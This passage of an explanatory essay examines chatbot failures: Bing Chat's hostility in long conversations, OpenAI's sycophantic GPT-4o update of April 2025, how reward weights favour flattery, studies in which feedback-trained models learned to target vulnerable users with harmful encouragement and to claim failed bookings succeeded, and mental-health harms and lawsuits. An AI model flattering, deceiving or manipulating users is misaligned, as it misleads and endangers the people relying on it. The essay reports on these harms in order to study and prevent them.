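| Start of testing | Source |
|---|---|
| Late 2020, in India, on earlier models | Microsoft's spokeswoman |
| 2021, in a small number of countries | The Verge |
| About a year before launch, mostly in India and Indonesia | A Microsoft executive |
| November 2022 or soon after | Digital Trends, Windows Central |

MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot "for years"* (2023) gives both of the earliest dates, and Digital Trends gives a range from November to January. The dates conflict mostly because Microsoft kept the codename Sydney while it replaced the underlying model. The first Sydney ran on a model called Turing-Megatron, and the last on OpenAI's best model. The early dates are for the first chat feature called Sydney, and the late ones are for something close to what Microsoft launched. *The Fall and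 Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, supports this by reporting that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety committee it shared with OpenAI. Gupta was therefore probably talking to a version of GPT-4, though Microsoft has not confirmed it.

The executive in the table, Mikhail Parakhin, ran Microsoft's advertising and web services. On 19 February 2023 he made the widely repeated statement on Twitter that nobody had complained in a year. The fullest text of it is in a comment under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. Parakhin called the behaviour "a genuine surprise" and wrote that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". His team had been focusing on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI).

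This was wrong, as Parakhin partly conceded when he later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*). Matsakis also found a complaint from a second forum user, who wanted the bot removed or "fixed completely". A customer service representative had replied by asking whether the complaint was about Bing.

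Parakhin may still have been sincere, because a complaint had to pass through several steps to reach him. Suppose 200 people in the trial received hostile replies, one in fifty posted about it, and one post in ten reached the right team. The team would have a 67% chance of hearing nothing. A year of silence was also weak evidence about the new model, since people may have been talking to an older one for much of that year.

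### Could the lab have found it?

Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose after Roose's own conversation with the chatbot, "These are things that would be impossible to discover in the lab" (quoted in Mollman).

The Indian complaint refutes the remark's implication that Microsoft had to launch in order to find out, though not its literal claim, because a trial with members of the public is not a lab. Microsoft had already run the kind of small trial that is supposed to reveal such problems, and the trial had revealed one. Nobody with the power to delay the launch appears to have read the result.

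The literal claim is also doubtful. Roose needed only a two-hour conversation, and Microsoft could have paid people to do the same. If twenty testers had each held one fifty-turn conversation, they would have had about an 86% chance of seeing at least one failure even from the least failure-prone chatbot in the earlier table. For the one with a constant 0.5% per-turn risk, the chance is over 99%. Microsoft and OpenAI had assembled a joint red team, but a red team looking for security holes and forbidden content could easily have seen a sulky reply and not counted it as a finding.

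Microsoft's first-week report made a weaker claim, that improving such a product "can't be done solely in the lab". This is easier to accept, because twenty testers would not have shown Microsoft how many of its users wanted to chat for two hours.

### The same weakness in later chatbots

In August 2025, two and a half years after Bing Chat's launch, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

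Bing's chatbot became hostile to its users, while ChatGPT could become too willing to go along with them. In both products, the safeguards worked at the start of a conversation but less well later. OpenAI had supplied the model for Bing, so it had good reason to check for this problem early.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) later measured how much ordinary performance declines over several turns. The researchers split the instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when the models got the full instructions at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models did almost as well as with the original wording, so dividing the instructions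 into pieces did not itself cause the decline.

The models' best attempts were only moderately worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts more than doubled. They tended to guess at a full answer before they had all the information, then build on that guess even after later messages contradicted it. The chatbot in the *Avatar* exchange similarly started with a wrong date and defended it.

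Much of the drop already appeared in two-turn conversations, so these results do not show that conversations get steadily worse as they get longer. The results measure the quality of work rather than safety, and newer models may do better.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to Bing's. They identified a pattern of internal activity in three openly available models that indicates how far a model is behaving like a standard helpful assistant, and tracked it through simulated conversations. The models stayed close to that role throughout conversations about coding, but drifted away from it when users talked about their emotional troubles or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. If larger commercial models behave the same way, a limit on turns is a poorly targeted safeguard. It interrupts programmers who could safely continue for hours,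 and it may still allow enough turns for a conversation about feelings to go wrong.

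## Training on user approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Bing's chatbot usually turned hostile only after an argument, but the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 could be too agreeable in response to a single question. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the business had potential. It also encouraged people's doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew that version within days.

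The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. YouTube and Facebook had used people's reactions to choose among posts and videos made by others, whereas OpenAI used them to shape what the model wrote.

### How reward signals combine

In its second post-mortem, published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI explained how it trains such an update. It starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text, trains it on examples of ideal replies, and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, and the training software scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores come from several *reward signals*, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users.

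OpenAI gave no formula, but the simplest one is a weighted sum, like the scores that rank posts in a feed. Suppose someone shows the chatbot a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The main signal has a weight of 1:

| Reply | Total with approval weighted 0.3 | Weighted 0.5 | Weighted 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
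| Candid | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Flattering | 0.87 | 1.05 | 1.23 |

The flattering reply scores higher overall once the weight on approval passes 0.5. In general, this threshold is the candid reply's lead on the main signal divided by the flattering reply's lead on approval, here 0.2 / 0.4.

This explains how changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. If two changes each act like adding 0.3 to the weight on approval, the candid reply still scores higher after either one alone, but it scores lower after both. OpenAI's early assessment was similar. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

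The weight at which approval changes the winning answer also depends on the question. In arithmetic, a wrong answer might score 0.8 lower than the right one on the main signal, so approval would need a weight above 2 for the wrong answer to win. If someone asks whether to leave a partner, the main signal may barely separate a good answer from a pleasing one. If the good answer leads by 0.05, a weight just over 0.125 is enough for the pleasing one to win. A model could therefore become a worse adviser while its scores in maths and coding stayed the same.

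Meta ran a real version of this experiment on its own chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then added a third signal that predicted whether a user would react to a reply with a heart. They compared three versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
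|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model had learned to say goodbye. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing. If Meta had judged the versions by hearts alone, it would have picked that one. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so a 28% increase meant only about 280 more per million messages.

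Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading replies and counting a word. Flattery is harder to count, because praise is sometimes deserved.

### From the tests to the rollback

The fullest outside account of the decision is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. One of these, called HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees.

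OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off. Its praise was extravagant, and it did too much to prolong conversations.

None of the formal checks supported the team. The offline evaluations of behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and some high-stakes subjects, such as suicide and health. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI hadn't made its research on emotional reliance on chatbots part of that process. OpenAI launched the model because users in the trial had liked it.

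- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the rollout. It expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it made no announcement in advance.
- On Friday 25 April, it completed the rollout. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "Improved both intelligence and personality."
- Over the weekend, staff monitored feedback while users complained about the flattery. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the problem.
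- On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The users who liked HH in the trial and those who hated it after launch were probably different people. An A/B test measures an average, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who complained as OpenAI's "most vocal users". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter post-mortem. If 1% of them strongly disliked the new personality, that would be five million people. HH may well have remained more popular than the version that replaced it. If so, OpenAI withdrew HH because the company no longer trusted popularity as a measure of quality.

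### What the A/B test should have told OpenAI

People tend to like sycophancy directed at them. In experiments described in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants talked to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot about conflicts. Those who used the sycophantic one rated its replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict.

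A win in an A/B test can therefore be evidence that an update is sycophantic. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 updates are sycophantic, and 90% of those win their A/B tests, compared with 60% of the sound ones. Then 90 sycophantic updates and 540 sound ones win, so a winning update has about a 14% chance of being sycophantic, up from 10% before the test.

Suppose that expert testers object to 60% of sycophantic updates and 10% of sound ones. They would then object to 54 sycophantic winners and 54 sound ones, so their objection raises the chance that this update is sycophantic to 50%. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often testers object to sound updates. OpenAI could have checked this against the four earlier updates of this kind that it had released to GPT-4o. Instead it weighed the testers' "subjective flags" against favourable metrics and went with the metrics.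 The programmer Simon Willison thought this was the company's biggest mistake.

In both accounts OpenAI had evidence of a problem, but they differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The accounts may be compatible if the discussion never became a formal test result. But if the Times has the order of events right, OpenAI's sentence is misleading, because the team responsible for noticing this problem had noticed it and named it.

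### The rollback was only partial

OpenAI told users that they were back on a version with "more balanced" behaviour. That version, which employees called GG, dated from late March. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

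The Times reports that OpenAI's teams traced HH's behaviour to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. But the second post-mortem says the April update added the thumbs signal, and GG was already too sycophantic without it. Either OpenAI had been using ratings in some other way before April, as its first post-mortem seems to imply, or something else was making the model flatter users. The thumbs signal probably made an existing problem worse.

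### Which promises did OpenAI keep?

The post-mortems contained a long list of promised changes. For some of them there is public evidence:

| Promise | Evidence since |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Done by August 2025 |
| Let users choose among several personalities | Done by November 2025 |
| Explain even small updates, including known limitations | At least partly done |
| Let personality and other behaviour problems block a launch | Unclear |
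| Give expert testers' impressions more weight | Unclear |
| Run an opt-in "alpha" trial before some launches | Unclear |
| Weight long-term satisfaction more heavily | Unclear |

The best evidence for the first is OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default that August. OpenAI graded replies to a fixed set of realistic conversations for sycophancy, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, and the standard GPT-5 scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

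OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This addresses the cause more directly than a new launch test does, but it makes the offline result harder to interpret, because a model trained against a grader may learn forms of sycophancy that the grader doesn't detect. The A/B figures are more convincing because they come from a random sample of replies to real users, though they also depend on how OpenAI defines sycophancy.

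OpenAI published safety results for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, including tests for disallowed content. Users got much less information about the GPT-4o update in April 2025.

Outsiders can't easily verify that behaviour problems can now block a launch, because a launch that OpenAI cancels leaves no public trace. A rule that lets testers overrule favourable metrics matters most when commercial pressure is high, and that pressure remained. Some users had protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

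### What researchers already knew

Research on sycophancy was several years old by April 2025. Ajeya Cotra warned in 2021 that training on human approval could produce models that pursue approval at the expense of everything else. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy on a large scale, using test questions written by language models. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, had its own sycophancy evaluation that year.

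Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants that developers had trained with human feedback, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All five showed sycophancy across four kinds of task:

- They praised an argument, poem or maths solution more if the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
- They backed down from correct answers when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
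- They gave less accurate answers after the user tentatively suggested a wrong one. Accuracy fell by up to 27%, and GPT-4 held up best.
- They analysed famous poems under the wrong poet's name if the user had made that mistake, even though they could identify the real author.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. Of 23 features, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But people also preferred truthful replies, and no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

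More recent work suggests that this explanation is too broad. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated appropriate agreement from agreement with claims that needed correcting. They found that much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. The preference also varied by dataset. In the one that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points among users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in a dataset from annotators in five countries.

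But the groups differed much more on moral and interpersonal questions than the averages suggest. When the user's claim on such a question was wrong, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the annotators in the five-country dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users choosing between replies to their own prompts, so of these groups they probably most resemble the people who click thumbs-up in ChatGPT. Paid annotators may therefore be a safer source of training data than users, at least for personal advice.

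### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Five months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested almost exactly what OpenAI was about to do. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with ordinary safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. They kept retraining it on these thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings until its scores stopped improving.

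The experiment used about 128,000 starting prompts in four settings:

| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Talking to a user as a therapist would | Encourage drug use, violence or theft if the user wanted to hear it |
| Booking travel with a faulty tool | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded |
| Advising on a risky choice | Leave out the drawbacks so that more users went ahead |
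| Political questions | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Every simulated user in these runs rewarded it, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% were "gameable", meaning they would approve of harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions. It gave those users harmful encouragement and the rest sensible advice.

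Such a small minority was enough because a model that can tell users apart can encourage bad habits only in those who approve of it. A model that encouraged everyone's bad habits would lose approval from 98 users in 100, while one that targets the other two gains their approval without losing any from the 98. Averaging over many sensible users therefore doesn't cancel out the effect of a few vulnerable ones.

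The researchers also tried to prevent the problem by mixing in standard safety training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them.

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad replies. Their descriptions of gameable users also implied that those people were gullible, although they report that the targeting did not depend on this. The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a model to target people who reward bad replies, if such people exist and the model can recognise them. It does not indicate how many real people would reward such replies.

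An off-the-shelf test might not have detected HH's flattery. When Williams and colleagues ran Sharma's sycophancy tests on their manipulative models, they often found little change from before training, and they found none in the model trained with 2% gameable users. However, HH's flattery was not confined to a few vulnerable people, so OpenAI could probably have detected it by collecting a few hundred bad ideas, asking HH and its predecessor about each, and having people judge the praise. The earlier research gave OpenAI a reason to do this.

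### Sycophancy in 2026

Sycophancy remains common in some models and rare in others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing when it shouldn't, and gave them to 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models, and averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested. Because the messages were written to provoke sycophancy, these rates are also weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

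The same study supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models seem to have been responding to the information about the user.

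Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in real conversations from March and April. About 6% of conversations asked for personal guidance, and Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, where a main reward signal often has no clear right answer to favour. When users pushed back, the rate was 18%, compared with 9% when they did not. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

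Anthropic then created training scenarios based on the ways people push back. Its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic on relationship questions half as often as Opus 4.6 in a difficult test. The test began partway through conversations in which earlier models had already given in. Anthropic acknowledges that it changed many other things between the two models, so the new training may not explain all of the improvement.

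These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because each company used its own prompts and definition of sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) also cites a concern that researchers usually score sycophancy with an automated judge that nobody has checked against human opinion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did check their judge, which agreed with the majority of human graders on 92% of 299 examples. Anthropic used one of its own models as the judge and manually verified only a small subset of the model's grades.

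### Deeply personal advice

OpenAI ended its second post-mortem by saying that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it "didn't see as much even a year ago" and had not made a primary focus. The growth may have surprised the company, but it already knew of this kind of use by 2020, when its staff debated whether to keep supplying a language model to Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, after users wrote that they relied on these chatbots to manage depression and anxiety.

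OpenAI could also have measured the growth as it happened, because it had users' conversations and models that could sort them. Anthropic got its 6% figure by having a model sort a random sample of existing conversations. If even one in twenty of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users was asking for such advice in April 2025, that was 25 million people a week.

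## Rare harms among hundreds of millions of users

Most people who ask a chatbot for personal advice want help with something like a break-up or an awkward colleague, but a few are suicidal or losing touch with reality. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, estimated how common this was. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* used that total to turn two of the percentages into numbers of people. The same sum works for the third:

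| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so user growth would have raised each number by 60% in six months even if the model had stayed the same.

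The estimates are rough. OpenAI's software has to find a few people among a great many, and the company warns that it must tolerate some false alarms to do so. Suppose 400,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and the software detects 80% of them (320,000) but also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 other users (about 240,000). OpenAI would then report about 560,000 people, or 0.07% of users, when the true rate was 0.05%, and more than two in five of those flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI could also be undercounting, since people in crisis don't always tell a chatbot.

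### How big a test would OpenAI have needed?

The *rule of three* is statisticians' name for the 3/*n* limit on the rate of a harm that never appears in testing. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With no cases among 1,000 testers, the limit is 0.3%, which would be 2.4 million people out of 800 million.

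At OpenAI's estimated rate for psychosis or mania, a panel of 1,000 typical users would include no cases about half the time. OpenAI would need about 4,300 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A panel of staff and contractors would probably be less likely to include a case, because people having a psychotic episode rarely sign up to test software.

An A/B test can be much larger. If OpenAI gave a new version to 0.1% of its users, 800,000 people would get it. In a week, about 560 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1,200 would show signs of suicidal planning. Suppose the old version, given to a group of the same size, answers about 56 of the 560 badly, and the new version answers about 112 badly. That difference is far too big to be chance. OpenAI could miss a smaller change, because a rise from 56 to 70 could easily be chance.

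So by 2025 the main obstacle may have been OpenAI's choice of what to measure; it was not sample size. In the trial of the April 2025 update, the favourable evidence was that users liked the replies and came back more often. A user who has stopped sleeping and believes he has made a historic discovery may also like the replies and come back more often.

OpenAI had already built some of the tools for a better count. In late 2024, Phang, Lampe and colleagues used a language model to label nearly 400,000 conversations for signs such as loneliness, vulnerability and dependence on the chatbot (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025). They based the labels partly on GPT-4o red-teaming data. None of the labels covered delusions, but OpenAI could have added one that did. The company had long tested new models on suicide and self-harm, but it did not add emotional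 reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release tests until October 2025.

### Would these people have been in crisis anyway?

Some people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic. If one adult in 1,000 were planning suicide in a given week, a group of 800 million adults would include 800,000 such people even if none of them used ChatGPT. OpenAI's counts have no comparison group, so they can't show whether ChatGPT caused or prevented harm.

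This is a good objection to blaming ChatGPT for the whole 1.2 million, but it does not excuse a bad reply to any of them. OpenAI can measure how its models reply to people in crisis without knowing what caused the crisis. For its October update it wrote more than 1,000 difficult test conversations on each subject and had software grade the replies. These are the shares that met its standards:

| Subject | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
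|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

The August model did best on the one subject that OpenAI had been testing before launch. One would expect this if builders mostly fix what they measure, but three numbers are too few to establish it. OpenAI also chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so 27% is not how often GPT-5 behaved well in ordinary use.

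In hard conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the October model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings, so a builder can't expect a precise score even from experts, but a model that fails most of the test is easy to recognise. OpenAI could have got that evidence before August by asking clinicians to write the test earlier.

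### Four weeks with a chatbot

To learn whether chatbots harm people, researchers need to compare people who differ only in their use of one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), published in March 2025, reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that randomized how people used ChatGPT, but not whether they used it. The researchers asked everyone to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished.

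By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average but spent slightly less time with other people. Since everyone used a chatbot, these changes may have come from something else, such as the time of year.

Participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. But they chose how long to spend on it, so the extra use may not have caused these differences. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

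Fang and colleagues assigned the kind of chatbot at random, so that comparison should be more reliable. People assigned to either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text, though this advantage shrank with heavy use. However, the researchers adjusted for time spent, which can bias the result because the engaging voice led people to stay longer, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text.

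Most participants did little more than the required five minutes, which limits what the trial can show about the people OpenAI had most reason to worry about. Phang and colleagues looked for those people in the live product, among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users almost never had conversations that contained a given emotional sign. Only the top tenth had such conversations regularly, and a few people had them more than half the time.

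In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of an openly available model to produce five chatbot personalities, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that tried to build a relationship with the user. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

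In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, so a short A/B test would have measured the relationship-seeking versions at their most appealing. People who used them felt sadder when conversations ended and became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people who used the cold versions.

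About 23% of participants in a study by Kirk and colleagues came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person will follow this pattern for every 11 who have emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model instead of political conversations with a cold one. They inferred this pattern from trends in weekly and daily ratings, so it is an early warning of dependence rather than a diagnosis.

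### Taking the chatbot away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, made the comparison that the 2025 trial lacked. They blocked more than thirty AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The two-week group also met more people in person, but their mood and broader well-being did not change detectably.

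Only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so most of these people were not using ChatGPT as a friend. Some said that without it, they asked family or colleagues their questions instead. If that is the main reason they felt less lonely, training a chatbot to be less affectionate will not prevent the loneliness, because a useful, businesslike one would have the same effect. However, participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so some of the small improvement may reflect what they expected to feel.

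The heaviest users gained no more from stopping than lighter users did. This casts some doubt on a causal reading of the 2025 trial, because if time with a chatbot makes people lonely, the heaviest users should have gained the most. People with the oldest accounts did gain more.

The habit also seems to reinforce itself. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI's support more highly only if they had chosen it. But talking to the AI made them more willing to choose it next time, even if they had originally asked for a person. Shi and colleagues found a similar shift over 28 days among 981 people in a study with OpenAI, but only when the conversations were personal.

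Bengio and colleagues describe mixed evidence on products designed as companions. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and dependence, while others find less loneliness or no measurable effect. More recently, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

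Like the experiments on YouTube's recommendations, these trials were too small to detect the rarest harms. Suppose a chatbot made one user in 1,000 much worse off, by two standard deviations, and had no effect on anyone else. The average would change by 0.002 standard deviations, about a fiftieth of the effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues measured.

It would be unethical to assign people in crisis to a worse chatbot to see what happens. But builders already assign users at random to different versions in A/B tests, and they could count how many people in each group later show signs of a crisis. Phang and colleagues believe that users should opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being. This is a sensible rule for researchers, but it is hard to reconcile with routine A/B tests of a chatbot's personality, which may affect users' well-being whether or not anyone measures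 it.

### What OpenAI and Character.AI changed

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. That month OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

On 2 September OpenAI published a plan for the next 120 days. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the plan included stronger protections for teenagers, easier access to emergency services, and a way to add trusted contacts. OpenAI had also begun using its reasoning models for conversations that showed acute distress, and said these models followed safety guidelines more consistently. By late October it had expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and revised ChatGPT's replies with help from more than 170 clinicians.

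OpenAI estimated that these changes had cut substandard replies in live use by 65% for suicide and self-harm and by about 80% for emotional reliance. The company set the standards, wrote the software that applied them and trained the model to meet them, so an outside check would be valuable. The two subjects it added to its pre-release tests are better evidence that it had revised its view of the risk, because they commit it to looking for these problems in later models, when the lawsuit may no longer be in the news.

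Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, had faced a similar lawsuit in 2024. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the suit alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. In late 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

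This was a much bigger concession than adding a filter, because it took the main product away from a group of loyal users. It also suggests that the company no longer expected to make such conversations safe enough for minors by improving the model, or at least no longer wanted to take the legal risk of trying.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, and users protested again.

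OpenAI had some warning that people would mind losing GPT-4o. In November 2024 Phang and colleagues surveyed 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice mode, asking among other things how they felt about changes to the model's voice or personality. Both heavy and ordinary users appeared sensitive to such changes, and heavy users reported slightly more distress. OpenAI could not have learned from the survey how many people would object to losing GPT-4o, or how strongly. Learning that probably required months of use by people who were free to grow fond of the model, so plausibly only deployment could have supplied the evidence.

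The protests over GPT-4o's removal are good evidence that users were attached to it but poor evidence that it harmed them, since people also complain when a favourite café closes. The protests also don't show that GPT-4o was good for these users, and clinicians preferred its successor by a wide margin in difficult mental health conversations.

Withdrawing a model may also carry risk. In the British trial, participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. When the trial ended, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. They had used it for only a month, five or ten minutes at a time, whereas some of GPT-4o's users had relied on it for more than a year. If a builder removes a model because it encourages unhealthy attachment, the users it most wants to protect will find the removal hardest. Giving them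 notice and time to adjust would be an easy precaution.

### Lawsuits and safeguards in late 2026

More lawsuits followed. In June, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported a Canadian mother's case. In July, a man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his manic thinking, according to *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026).

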